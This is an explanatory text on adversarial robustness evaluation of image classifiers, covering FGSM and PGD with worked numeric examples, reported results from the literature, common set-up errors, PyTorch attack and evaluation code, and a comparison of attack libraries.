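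In a deep network, changing one pixel can alter the effect of changing another, and a gradient computed at the original image does not include these interactions. Suppose the loss near an image depends on two pixels, and changes of $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ raise it by:

$$\delta_1 + \delta_2 - 15\,\delta_1\delta_2$$

The gradient at the original image is (1, 1), so FGSM raises both pixels. With a budget of 0.01, this is the best choice. With a budget of 0.1, the approximation predicts that the loss will rise by 0.2, but it rises by only 0.05. Raising one pixel and lowering the other would have increased the loss by 0.15.

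Hummel and colleagues saw the same dependence on the budget in their MNIST network. They compared FGSM with PGD, which takes many small steps within the budget and recomputes the gradient after each one. At a budget of 0.02, accuracy was 97.67% under FGSM and 97.58% under PGD, so the straight-line approximation barely weakened the attack. At 0.15, accuracy was 60.20% under FGSM and 32.47% under PGD. An owner who had run only FGSM would have overestimated the network's accuracy under PGD by nearly a factor of two. The gap narrowed again at 0.30, where accuracy under FGSM was 1.72%, mainly because PGD could reduce it little further.

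A larger step can fool a classifier less often. On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues report error rates between 63% and 69% under FGSM for budgets from 2 to 32 pixel levels, so increasing the budget made little difference. When they aimed a single step at the least likely class, an ordinary network's accuracy rose from 27.2% at a budget of 8 levels to 29.5% at 16. Accuracy could not rise under a perfect attack, since every change allowed at 8 is also allowed at 16. It can rise under FGSM because the method always moves by the full budget and may step over an adversarial example closer to the original image.

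### The 2014 results

Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on several kinds of model. The table gives the share of altered test inputs that each model misclassified and, where reported, its average confidence in those wrong answers.

| Model | Data | L∞ budget | Error | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s against 7s | 0.25 | 99% | – |
| Softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
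| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Twelve maxout networks combined | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | – |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, preprocessed | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

A maxout network is a deep network in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. The logistic regression model had an error rate of 1.6% on the unaltered 3s and 7s. Under attack, the softmax classifier did worse than random guessing, which would be wrong about 90% of the time with ten classes. Combining twelve networks gave little protection. The combined model's error rate was 87.9% even when the attack used the gradient of just one of them.

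The RBF network still made many mistakes, but its confidence dropped from an average of 60.6% on clean images to 1.2% on the adversarial images it misclassified. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as support for the linear explanation. They also tried to build deeper networks with similar units, but those that resisted the attack had high error rates on their training data.

These figures are difficult to compare with modern ones. The MNIST budget of 0.25 is on the usual scale from 0 to 1, but the CIFAR-10 budget of 0.1 applies to preprocessed values with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it is not a tenth of the pixel range and cannot be compared directly with the customary 8/255. The models in the table also had no training to resist attacks. The results are good evidence that one step requiring little computation could defeat ordinary classifiers in 2014, but they are not a benchmark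 for a current defence.

### What FGSM is good for now

FGSM is useful as a quick check for obvious faults before a longer evaluation, because it needs only one gradient per input, while a 20-step PGD attack needs twenty. If an undefended image classifier keeps nearly all its accuracy under FGSM at a commonly used perturbation budget, the tester should first suspect a mistake, such as a budget set on the wrong input scale. If accuracy drops to almost zero, the owner already knows that the classifier isn't robust at that budget.

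FGSM also gives the tester a baseline for stronger attacks. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that an iterative attack does better than a single-step one, because an iterative attack that does worse often contains an error. Recent studies still report FGSM as a baseline. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), for example, describes tests with FGSM and PGD at every MNIST budget from 0 to 0.4 in steps of 0.01, plus a separate L2 attack.

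The low cost matters even more in adversarial training, which needs fresh adversarial examples for every batch. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on an equal mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss on FGSM examples:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}L(\theta, x, y) + \tfrac{1}{2}L\big(\theta,\; x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)),\; y\big)$$

The error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although average confidence in the remaining mistakes was still high, at 81.4%. Training with random noise, which changed each pixel by plus or minus $\varepsilon$, barely helped and left the error rate at 86.2%. This fits the linear account because such noise rarely resembles the attack.

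Plain FGSM training is now well behind the best methods. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained the same CIFAR-10 architecture in more than twenty ways and tested the results with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Plain FGSM training reached a robust accuracy of 37.28%, compared with 50.49% for a version of PGD training that averages the model's weights over time. But NuAT, a refined single-step method that adds a penalty when the network's outputs on clean and altered images differ too much, reached 50.10% in about 2,900 seconds, while the PGD version took about 7,000. These refinements do not transfer reliably to harder data. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, NuAT fell to 14.41%, compared with 26.90% for the PGD version.

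### Why it must not be the only attack

Carlini and colleagues write that FGSM was "never intended to be a strong attack" and should never be the only one in an evaluation. One reason is its approximation error, which threw the result off by almost 28 percentage points even on Hummel and colleagues' undefended MNIST network. The error can be far larger on a model that has learned to resist FGSM specifically, because it may still fail under PGD.

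This can happen suddenly during training. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, retrained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples. Within one epoch (a pass through the training data), its accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 45% to 0.5%. The network still resisted FGSM, and closer tracking showed its clean accuracy rising during the collapse. Someone monitoring only those two figures would have thought training was going well.

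A network trained on FGSM examples may also learn to recognise the attack. Kurakin and colleagues found that such a network could classify FGSM images more accurately than clean ones, an effect they called "label leaking". FGSM uses the correct label to compute its change to the image, and the change is so predictable that the network can learn to infer the label from it. The effect disappeared when they used an iterative attack or one that did not use the correct label. They therefore advise testers who use a single-step attack to compute the loss against the model's predicted label.

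Using the predicted label instead of the correct one changes FGSM's output only for images the model already got wrong, because the two labels are otherwise the same. This prevents the attack from accidentally correcting those images, but a network that has learned to recognise FGSM's pattern can still use it on all the others.

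## PGD: many small steps kept within the budget

PGD (projected gradient descent) repeats the FGSM step many times at a smaller size. It computes a new gradient at each point it reaches, so it can change direction when the loss stops rising. If a step leaves the permitted set, the attack projects the input back to the nearest permitted point. The method is called "descent" because it lowers the negative of the loss, which is the same as raising the loss.

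### The algorithm line by line

Suppose the tester attacks an input $x$ with correct class $y$ under an L∞ budget of $\varepsilon$. PGD also needs a step size $\alpha$, a number of steps $T$ and a number of runs $R$.

1. Add a random number between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ to every input value and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1. This is the starting point $x^0$.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current point, $g^t = \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)$.
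3. Move every value by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss: $z = x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(g^t)$.
4. Project $z$ onto the ball, so that no value differs from its original by more than $\varepsilon$.
5. Clip every value to the range from 0 to 1. The result is $x^{t+1}$.
6. Run the model on $x^{t+1}$ and store the point if it is the best so far.
7. Go back to line 2 until the run has taken $T$ steps.
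8. Restart from a new random point until there have been $R$ runs, and return the best point from all of them.

If $\Pi$ stands for lines 4 and 5 together, the update is:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Each step has to compute the gradient at the current point $x^t$. Mądry and colleagues write $x$ there in their formula, which is harmless as shorthand. Code that followed the formula literally would use the same gradient at every step and, given enough steps, end at the FGSM point.

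PGD with a single step of size $\varepsilon$ from the original input is FGSM. For a targeted attack, the tester changes the loss and the sign of the step as in targeted FGSM.

Taking the sign of the gradient moves each value by exactly $\alpha$ at every step, however large or small the gradient is. Mądry and colleagues use the sign because it makes the step size easier to set. Under an L2 budget, the matching step is the gradient rescaled to length $\alpha$, $\alpha\,g^t / \lVert g^t\rVert_2$.

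Line 6 needs a definition of "best". If the tester only wants robust accuracy, any misclassified point will do, and the attack on that input can stop as soon as it finds one. Otherwise, the attack should rank misclassified points above correctly classified ones, then compare losses within each group. Choosing by loss alone can return a correctly classified point even when the attack has found a misclassified one. For example, if a three-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and the others 0.30 each, the point is correctly classified and the loss is 0.92. If at another point the correct class gets 0.45 and the others get 0.50 and 0.05, that point is misclassified, but its loss is only 0.80.

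Restarts multiply the computation, so ten runs of 20 steps need 200 gradients for each input, though many inputs need far fewer. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve networks trained to resist such attacks, allowing up to 1,000 steps per image. Among the images whose classification PGD managed to change, the median attack took two or three steps on every network. Nearly all the computation went to images whose classification never changed.

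### The projection formulas

Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, define the projection of a point $z$ as the permitted point at the smallest Euclidean distance from it:

$$\Pi(z) = \underset{x' \in S}{\text{argmin}}\ \lVert x' - z\rVert_2$$

Here $S$ is the permitted set. In general, finding the nearest point in $S$ is a separate optimisation problem, and solving it after every step would take a lot of computation. For the L∞ and L2 balls, a direct formula gives the nearest point, and Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give this as the reason PGD is practical for these two sets.

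The L∞ ball is a box, so the attack can treat each value separately:

$$\Pi_\infty(z)_i = \min\big(x_i + \varepsilon,\ \max(x_i - \varepsilon,\ z_i)\big)$$

For the L2 ball, the attack measures the whole change and shrinks it if it is too long:

$$\Pi_2(z) = x + (z - x)\cdot\min\left(1,\ \frac{\varepsilon}{\lVert z - x\rVert_2}\right)$$

If $z = x$, there is nothing to shrink, and code has to avoid the division by zero.

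Suppose a step brings the total change to (0.3, 0.4), which has an L2 length of 0.5, and the budget is 0.25. The L∞ projection gives (0.25, 0.25), and the L2 projection gives (0.15, 0.20). The L2 projection keeps the direction of the change, while the L∞ projection alters it by reducing only the values that exceed the budget.

The valid range from 0 to 1 is also a box. Under L∞, the two boxes overlap in a smaller box, and clipping to one and then the other gives the exact nearest point in the overlap:

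$$x^{t+1}_i = \min\big(1,\ x_i + \varepsilon,\ \max(0,\ x_i - \varepsilon,\ z_i)\big)$$

Under L2, projecting onto the ball and then clipping still gives a permitted point, because the original values lie between 0 and 1 and clipping never moves a value further from its original. But the result may not be the nearest permitted point. For example, if the original input is (0.9, 0.5), the budget is 0.5 and a step lands on (1.5, 1.3), shrinking the change gives (1.2, 0.9) and clipping then gives (1.0, 0.9). The nearest permitted point is about (1.0, 0.99), so the attack has left some of its budget unused, although later steps may recover it.

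### A two-input example

An example with only two inputs is small enough to follow by hand. Let $a$ and $b$ be the changes to the two inputs, each limited to between −1 and 1. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class:

$$m = 0.3 - 2a + 2a^2 - 0.1b$$

The model is wrong when $m < 0$, so the attack tries to lower $m$. The slope of $m$ is $-2 + 4a$ with respect to $a$ and $-0.1$ with respect to $b$.

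At the original input, (0, 0), both slopes are negative, so FGSM raises both inputs by the full budget and lands on (1, 1). The linear approximation predicts that the margin will fall by 2.1, to −1.8, but the actual margin there is 0.2, so the attack fails. The slope with respect to $a$ is −2 at the start but changes sign at $a = 0.5$, and raising $a$ further increases the margin. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the classifier makes errors where both changes are between about 0.17 and 0.88, but FGSM's single step goes past all of these points.

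PGD with a step size of 0.4, started at (0, 0) instead of a random point to keep the arithmetic simple, behaves as follows.

| Step | $a$ | $b$ | Margin $m$ | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | raise $a$, raise $b$ |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.22 | raise $a$, raise $b$ |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.10 | lower $a$, raise $b$ |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.0, projected from 1.2 | −0.28 | raise $a$, raise $b$ |
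| 4 | 0.8 | 1.0, projected from 1.4 | −0.12 | lower $a$, raise $b$ |
| 5 | 0.4 | 1.0, projected from 1.4 | −0.28 | raise $a$, raise $b$ |

One step is enough to cause an error. The next step overshoots the lowest point at $a = 0.5$, and the margin rises from −0.22 to −0.10. The new gradient has the opposite sign for $a$, so PGD reverses direction along $a$, which FGSM cannot do because it takes only one step. $b$ reaches the edge of the permitted range, and projection holds it there while $a$ continues to move.

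From step 3 onwards, the attack alternates between (0.4, 1.0) and (0.8, 1.0). The lowest margin in the permitted set is −0.30, at (0.5, 1.0), but steps of 0.4 from zero always skip that point. A step size of 0.1 would reach it in ten steps.

Doldo and colleagues found that the same thing happens on real networks. In one run against a CIFAR-10 model, PGD settled into a two-point cycle after 845 steps. If the model is deterministic and the step size is fixed, a repeated point gives the same gradient, so PGD repeats the same moves and the remaining steps cannot find anything new. Stopping at the first repeated point did not change the measured robust accuracy of any of the twelve networks. It saved more than 90% of the steps on seven of them, but less than 2% on two of the CIFAR-100 networks.

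Overshooting is also why the attack stores the best point. In the table, every point after the first step is misclassified, so even the last one would count as a success. Raising the constant in the formula from 0.3 to 0.5 makes the model slightly more robust, and the margins after the first four steps become −0.02, 0.10, −0.08 and 0.08. A ten-step attack then causes an error at five of its ten points but ends on a correctly classified one. Code that returned only the last point would report that the attack had failed.

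Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found this mistake in the PGD code of Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks, the four most widely used Python libraries for such attacks at the time. They fixed it with a wrapper that records the best point along the path. The wrapper adds almost no computation, since the attack already runs the model at each point to compute the gradient. Only the last point needs an extra forward pass.

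### Why the start is random

A run that starts from the original input can get stuck where a run from elsewhere would not. The loss formula used earlier to show FGSM's approximation error is a simple case. Changes of $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ to two pixels raise the loss by:

$$\delta_1 + \delta_2 - 15\,\delta_1\delta_2$$

With a budget of 0.1, FGSM gains only 0.05 of a possible 0.15. Steps of 0.02 from the original image barely help. The two pixels have equal gradients, so they move together to 0.06, then 0.08, then back to 0.06, and the gain never exceeds 0.066. If the run starts from (0.05, −0.05) instead, the pixels separate, and the attack reaches (0.1, −0.1) in five steps and gains the full 0.15.

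An exact tie like this is unlikely in a real network, but the gradient at an original image can be misleading for other reasons. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) plotted the loss of an ImageNet network that had been trained on single-step adversarial examples. The loss bent sharply close to the original images, where the gradient was a poor guide to the wider surface. So they used half the budget for a random step to leave this area, then computed one gradient and used the rest for a signed step towards the class with the lowest predicted probability.

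With an L∞ budget of 16/256, the ordinary single-step attack caused errors on 26.6% of 10,000 test images. Adding the random step raised this to 64.8%. Taking two gradient steps from the original image reached 58.3%, so a random first step worked better than a gradient step on this network. On an ordinary network of the same design, the random step raised the error rate from 69.6% to 80.0%, but two gradient steps raised it to 86.3%. A random first step therefore beat a gradient step only on networks with misleading gradients, although adding a random start to the single-step attack helped on every network tested.

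A random start can also be unlucky, which is why PGD restarts. Gowal and colleagues describe a linear classifier with one input and three classes, in which the loss rises towards both ends of the permitted interval. The model makes errors at one end but not at the other. A run that starts in the wrong half climbs to the harmless end and stays there, and this happens half the time. If each run succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $R$ runs succeeds is:

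$$1 - (1-p)^R$$

Two runs therefore succeed 75% of the time in this example. In a more extreme version, two runs succeed only 25% of the time, so a single run succeeds about 13% of the time. Ten runs would succeed 76% of the time.

### From the basic iterative method to PGD

The main parts of PGD are older than the names FGSM and PGD. Biggio and colleagues' attack on PDF malware detectors already took steps of a fixed length along the gradient and projected the file's features back to the boundary whenever they went beyond the maximum distance. It stopped when another step changed the detector's score too little.

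In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) extended FGSM to create the version for L∞ budgets. They called it the basic iterative method, and other papers call it BIM or I-FGSM. It starts at the original image, takes signed steps and clips each result to the budget and the valid pixel range. On a scale from 0 to 255, they moved each pixel by one level per step and set the number of steps to the smaller of $\varepsilon + 4$ and $1.25\varepsilon$. That gives 10 steps for a budget of 8 levels and 20 for a budget of 16, enough for a pixel to reach the edge of the budget with a few steps to spare.

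In a comparison on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, FGSM halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest budgets, but accuracy then fell little further until the budget passed 32 levels. At very large budgets it dropped close to zero, mainly because FGSM added so much noise that people could not recognise the images either. At budgets below 48 levels, the basic iterative method fooled the network more often than FGSM, with finer changes that left the images intact.

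Mądry and colleagues added the random start in 2017, citing the random step of Tramèr and colleagues from a few weeks earlier. They also interpreted the method in terms of robust optimisation, a field they trace back to the statistician Abraham Wald. Its aim is to find the solution with the best worst case. An attack tries to reach the worst-case loss, and adversarial training adjusts the weights to lower it. The tester can therefore compare FGSM, the basic iterative method and PGD by how high a loss each one finds.

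The basic iterative method and PGD differ only in where they start, so an evaluation gains little from running both. Carlini and colleagues call them "nearly identical" and recommend running a different kind of attack instead. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which compared defences under 15 attacks, included the basic iterative method but left out PGD because the two often give very similar results.

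*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) makes the same point about a published defence that was tested with both methods and a third that adds momentum, so that each step also carries over part of the previous direction. If one of the three attacks fails, the others probably will too, so three failures are hardly more informative than one.

In the same evaluation, the basic iterative method tended to beat PGD, although a random start should not normally hurt. The random start probably put PGD at a disadvantage because both attacks took only ten steps of $\varepsilon/10$. In ten steps, a pixel that starts at its original value can just reach the edge of the budget, but one that starts at $-\varepsilon/2$ and has to increase can only reach $+\varepsilon/2$. More steps would probably have removed this disadvantage, which fits the paper's conclusion that the attacks had not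 converged.

### What 100,000 random starts found

The loss of a deep network can have many local maxima within the budget, points from which no small move raises the loss. A gradient method may stop at one where the loss is well below the highest possible. Earlier researchers had concluded that finding the maximum was intractable and settled for linear approximations such as FGSM. Mądry and colleagues tested how serious the problem was by running PGD from many starting points on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, against both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

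In sets of 20 runs on the same image, the loss rose fairly consistently and soon levelled off. The researchers then ran PGD from 100,000 uniformly random starting points around each of five example images, continuing until the loss stopped rising. For each image and network, the final losses fell in a narrow range with no outliers. The adversarially trained networks had much lower final losses than the ordinary ones, but they were similarly concentrated.

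These runs had not all found the same adversarial example. The distances between the final points were close to what one would expect for two points chosen at random in the ball. Ignoring clipping, that distance is about:

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{2n/3}$$

For a CIFAR-10 image with a budget of 8/255, this is an L2 distance of 1.42, while the farthest permitted point is only 1.74 from the original image. The angles between the changes were close to 90 degrees, so one change would hardly help to predict another. Along the straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point.

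Some of the adversarial changes pointed against the gradient at the original image. Under the linear approximation, those changes would lower the loss, so FGSM could not have found them. The changes also aligned less with the original gradient as they grew larger, which is further evidence that one gradient is not enough at larger budgets.

### The "universal" first-order adversary

Mądry and colleagues generalized from these results to all first-order attacks, which use only the loss and its gradient. Because PGD reached about the same loss from 100,000 different starting points, they reasoned that any much higher maximum must be hard to find by following gradients. Other first-order attacks should then do no better than PGD, and a network that withstands PGD should withstand them too. They therefore called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary.

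They compared the idea to modern cryptography, which guarantees security only against attackers with limited computing time. Since most optimisation in machine learning relies on gradients, they thought security against first-order attacks would be a similarly useful guarantee. As further support, they reported that no other attack they tried on their PGD-trained networks lowered accuracy more than PGD did.

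They presented the central step as a conjecture and acknowledged that isolated maxima with a much higher loss might exist. Their experiment does limit how easily PGD could reach such maxima. If three in every 100,000 starts led to one, 100,000 independent starts would have about a 5% chance of never finding one. PGD was therefore unlikely to find a much higher loss on the images they examined just by restarting more times.

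But all the runs used the same algorithm, so they could share a weakness. In the two-input example, PGD with a step size of 0.4 eventually reaches a margin between −0.30 and −0.22 from any starting point. These results are close together, but most runs never reach the true minimum. Even a small difference in loss may be enough to change the answer on an image close to the decision boundary.

The clustering was also observed in particular networks, and others can have a loss surface that is harder for PGD to search. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) examined two defences that add a penalty on the logits during training. Both distorted the loss surface enough that PGD with default settings gave misleading results, but neither made the network truly robust. Using many random restarts and searching thoroughly over PGD's settings revealed adversarial examples that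 the default attack had missed.

Later attacks using the same gradients did better than PGD, even on Mądry and colleagues' own MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. One of them, Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD, adjusts its step size as it runs and reached a higher average loss than PGD with momentum did at any of seven fixed step sizes.

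## Setting up the attack in code

Running FGSM and PGD on a PyTorch image classifier requires the network's code and weights, labelled test images and about thirty lines of attack code. Most mistakes happen in the set-up around the attack. Few crash the program, and most make the model look more robust than it is.

### The procedure in order

1. Load the weights into the network.
2. Put normalisation inside the model. Most image networks subtract a mean from each colour channel and divide by a standard deviation, and the attack should work on the pixels before this happens.
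3. Switch the model to evaluation mode.
4. Measure clean accuracy and compare it with the figure from training.
5. Run the attack.
6. Save the altered images and classify the saved copies.
7. Check numerically that every saved image is within the budget and the valid range.

The code below covers the first three steps and defines both attacks. The means and standard deviations are commonly used values for CIFAR-10, and `net` is the owner's network.

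```python
import torch
import torch.nn.functional as F
from torchvision.transforms import Normalize

net.load_state_dict(torch.load("weights.pt", weights_only=True))
norm = Normalize((0.4914, 0.4822, 0.4465), (0.2023, 0.1994, 0.2010))
model = torch.nn.Sequential(norm, net).eval()      # pixels in, logits out

def gradient(x, y):                                # also reports which answers are wrong
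    x = x.clone().requires_grad_(True)
    logits = model(x)
    loss = F.cross_entropy(logits, y, reduction="sum")
    return torch.autograd.grad(loss, x)[0], logits.argmax(1) != y

def fgsm(x, y, eps):
    return (x + eps * gradient(x, y)[0].sign()).clamp(0, 1)

def pgd(x, y, eps, alpha, steps, restarts):
    best = x.clone()
    left = torch.arange(len(x), device=x.device)   # images not yet broken
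    for _ in range(restarts):
        x0, y0 = x[left], y[left]
        noise = torch.empty_like(x0).uniform_(-eps, eps)
        adv = (x0 + (noise * 255).round() / 255).clamp(0, 1)
        for _ in range(steps + 1):                 # the extra pass checks the last point
            if len(left) == 0:
                return best
            g, wrong = gradient(adv, y0)
            best[left[wrong]] = adv[wrong]         # store successes, then drop them
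            left, x0, y0, adv, g = (t[~wrong] for t in (left, x0, y0, adv, g))
            adv = adv + alpha * g.sign()           # step
            adv = adv.clamp(x0 - eps, x0 + eps).clamp(0, 1)   # project, then clip
    return best
```

`weights_only=True` matters when the weights come from somebody else, because a weights file can contain arbitrary Python objects, and loading one without this restriction can run an attacker's code. Debian's security tracker entry *CVE-2026-31229* describes this flaw in a testing library.

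The second block runs the attack and checks the results. The number of steps and restarts here is only an example.

```python
eps, n, clean, robust = 8/255, 0, 0, 0
for x, y in test_loader:                           # pixels from 0 to 1, no augmentation
    with torch.no_grad():
        ok = model(x).argmax(1) == y
    adv = pgd(x, y, eps, alpha=2/255, steps=100, restarts=10)
    assert adv.min() >= 0 and adv.max() <= 1       # valid range
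    saved = (adv * 255).round().to(torch.uint8)    # write this to disk
    z = saved.float() / 255                        # classify what a reader would load
    assert (z - x).abs().max() <= eps + 1e-6       # budget
    with torch.no_grad():
        still_ok = ok & (model(z).argmax(1) == y)
    n += len(y)
    clean += ok.sum().item()
    robust += still_ok.sum().item()
print(clean / n, robust / n)
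```

This loop is best run first with a budget of 0, one step and one restart. The attack then has to return the original images, so both printed figures should match the clean accuracy from training. If both figures are too low, the fault is probably in the weights, the labels or the normalisation. If only the second is too low, the attack code is damaging the images. After that, a short run at the real budget on a few hundred images will expose most other errors.

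### Errors of scale

The most common error of scale is to apply the budget after normalisation. The network receives $u = (x - \mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, so a pixel change of $\Delta x$ becomes:

$$\Delta u = \frac{\Delta x}{\sigma}$$

The red channel has a standard deviation of 0.2023, so a budget of 8/255 in pixel units is $0.0314 / 0.2023 = 0.155$ in normalised units. If the tester applies 8/255 to the normalised values instead, the pixels can move by only $0.0314 \times 0.2023 = 0.0063$, or about 1.6 levels out of 255. The attack then has a fifth of its intended budget, so the measured robust accuracy is too high. Code that has to work in normalised units needs a separate budget for each channel, here 0.155, 0.157 and 0.156.

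A similar mistake is to use a budget of 8/255 on pixels that run from 0 to 255. Each value then moves by about 0.03 of a level, and rounding removes the whole change, so robust accuracy equals clean accuracy.

Clipping to the wrong range usually makes the classifier look less robust than it is. Normalised red values run from about −2.43 to 2.51. If the attack clips them to between 0 and 1, then on the original 0-to-1 scale every pixel darker than the channel mean takes the mean value, and every pixel brighter than 0.69 becomes 0.69. The lost detail lowers accuracy even in the trial run with a budget of 0, so the error is easy to spot there. If the code does not clip at all, the attack can use pixel values such as −0.02, which no ordinary image file can store, and some of its successes are invalid.

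Rounding can also undo a successful attack. An image file normally stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so saving can shift a value by up to half a level. An attack that stops as soon as the classifier's answer changes often ends just past the decision boundary, where such a shift may restore the correct answer. The success rate then falls when the tester reloads the files. The code above avoids this by rounding the random start to whole levels. If the original images have 8-bit values and both the budget and the step size are whole levels, every point that PGD tests is a valid 8-bit image. An L2 attack does not guarantee this, so it should test rounded copies during the search. The tester should also save in a lossless format such as PNG, because JPEG compression changes the pixels.

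### Errors in the model and its gradient

A PyTorch network behaves differently in training and evaluation modes. In training mode, dropout switches off random units, so the same image can get different answers on different runs. Batch normalisation uses the mean and variance of the current batch, so the answer for one image depends on the others in the batch. It also updates its stored averages on every forward pass, so a long attack gradually changes the model under test. Accuracy may then vary with the batch size, or clean accuracy may change after the attack. Calling `eval()` prevents this, unless later code switches the model back to training mode.

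PyTorch's cross-entropy function takes logits and applies softmax itself. If the network already ends in a softmax layer, the function applies softmax a second time, to probabilities between 0 and 1. With ten classes, even a perfectly confident correct answer then gets a probability of only $e/(e+9) \approx 0.23$, so the loss can't fall below 1.46. It also can't rise above 2.46. High accuracy with a loss that stays near 1.46 on clean inputs is a clear sign of this mistake.

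The extra softmax may do little harm to PGD with signed steps. In a two-class model, for example, it doesn't change the sign of the gradient, apart from rounding error. It does more harm to losses that compare logits directly, because differences between probabilities barely change when the model is very confident. Removing the last softmax layer fixes this and doesn't change the predicted class.

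Preprocessing can cut off the gradient. If the model's code converts the image to a NumPy array or detaches it from the computation graph, PyTorch can no longer trace the loss back to the pixels and usually stops with an error. Rounding is harder to notice, because PyTorch treats its derivative as zero and continues. FGSM then returns the original image, and PGD never leaves its random starting points. Before a long run, the tester should print the share of nonzero gradient values. The tester can remove accidental rounding from the attacked model, but a defence that blocks gradients by design needs a different attack.

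A targeted attack subtracts the step instead of adding it, so a sign error is easy to make when switching from an untargeted attack. With the wrong sign, the target's probability falls from step to step and the attack almost never succeeds. In an untargeted attack, the wrong sign makes the model more accurate than it was on clean images. Switching to a targeted attack also requires changing the test for success from "differs from $y$" to "equals $t$". If the code tests whether the prediction differs from $t$, it counts nearly every unaltered image as a success, because the model didn't predict the target to begin with.

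### What a full run costs

A test of 10,000 images with 100 steps and 10 restarts needs

$$10{,}000 \times 100 \times 10 = 10{,}000{,}000$$

forward-and-backward passes, counting each image separately. In batches of 128, that is about 78,000 passes through the network. Timings from Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a comparison of attack code, give a rough idea of how long this takes. On an Nvidia V100 graphics processor, PGD took 260.9 seconds for about 1,000 steps against a large CIFAR-10 network. If this is the time for one batch of 128, as seems likely, the full test would take about 5.7 hours. For a smaller network in the same comparison, with a time of 37.1 seconds, it would take about 48 minutes.

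Dropping broken images saves much of this time and does not change robust accuracy. Suppose the model misclassifies 500 of the 10,000 images from the start, the first run breaks 4,000 more after an average of 10 steps, and the other 5,500 survive every run. Ignoring the first 500, which cost almost nothing, the number of passes is:

$$\underbrace{4{,}000 \times 10}_{\text{broken}} + \underbrace{5{,}500 \times 100 \times 10}_{\text{surviving}} = 5{,}540{,}000$$

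That is 45% fewer passes than attacking every image in every run. Most of the passes go to images the model still classifies correctly under attack, so the total is roughly the full number of passes multiplied by the robust accuracy. An undefended model that misclassifies every image in the first run would need fewer than 100,000 passes.

As images drop out, the batches shrink and the processor handles fewer images in parallel. Cinà and colleagues list 10 seconds for 1,000 steps of PGD on a single image, compared with about 2.2 seconds per image in a batch of 128, again assuming the times are for one batch. For a large test, it is therefore better to finish one restart on the whole test set, then regroup the images on which the attack failed into full batches for the next restart.

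### Choosing a library

A library saves the tester from writing the attack but does not prevent most set-up errors. The table compares what the caller must supply to each of four Python libraries.

| Library | Input | Documented settings |
|---|---|---|
| SecML-Torch | wrapped PyTorch model, with optional normalisation, and a data loader | L2 example: budget 0.4, 100 steps of 0.01 |
| Foolbox | wrapped model with its pixel range, plus images and labels | L∞ example: eight budgets from 0 to 1 in one call |
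| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) | wrapped model and NumPy arrays | Auto-PGD: 5 random starts |
| Torchattacks | PyTorch model that returns logits, images from 0 to 1 | PGD: budget 8/255, 10 steps of 2/255, random start |

SecML-Torch (version 1.4) is a good first choice for a PyTorch model. It has its own PGD implementation and can run the ones in Foolbox and the Adversarial Library (AdvLib), so the tester can compare them through one interface. It can also monitor an attack as it runs and combine the results of several attacks.

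Foolbox works with PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX. Its latest release, 3.3.4, dates from March 2024, and the newest PyTorch version it lists as tested is 1.10.1, so an owner with a recent PyTorch should try it on a small model first. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Foolbox Native*, version 3.3.3 added a check that inputs lie within the stated pixel range, which catches one of the errors above. The same release fixed the AdamPGD attack, which had not been using the Adam optimiser.

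ART also covers attacks other than evasion, such as poisoning and model extraction. pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page lists 1.20.1, from July 2025, as the latest version. releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page lists all versions up to that one as affected by the weight-loading flaw and rates its severity 9.8 out of 10. The flaw is in the component for Kubeflow, a system for running machine-learning jobs on a cluster, so a local test that loads its own weights doesn't need to use the affected code.

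Torchattacks' code is the simplest to read. Its PGD function is close to the one above, but it has no restarts, does not drop broken images and returns the last point instead of the best one. In 2021, Pintor and colleagues criticised returning the last point. The caller can add restarts by running the attack several times and keeping every success. If the images are already normalised, the caller has to supply the means and standard deviations through `set_normalization_used`, as Torchattacks' *Adversarial Attacks for PyTorch* page explains.

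CleverHans is now mainly of historical interest. Many older papers used its code, and Goodfellow, Kurakin and Carlini helped write its technical report, first posted in 2016.

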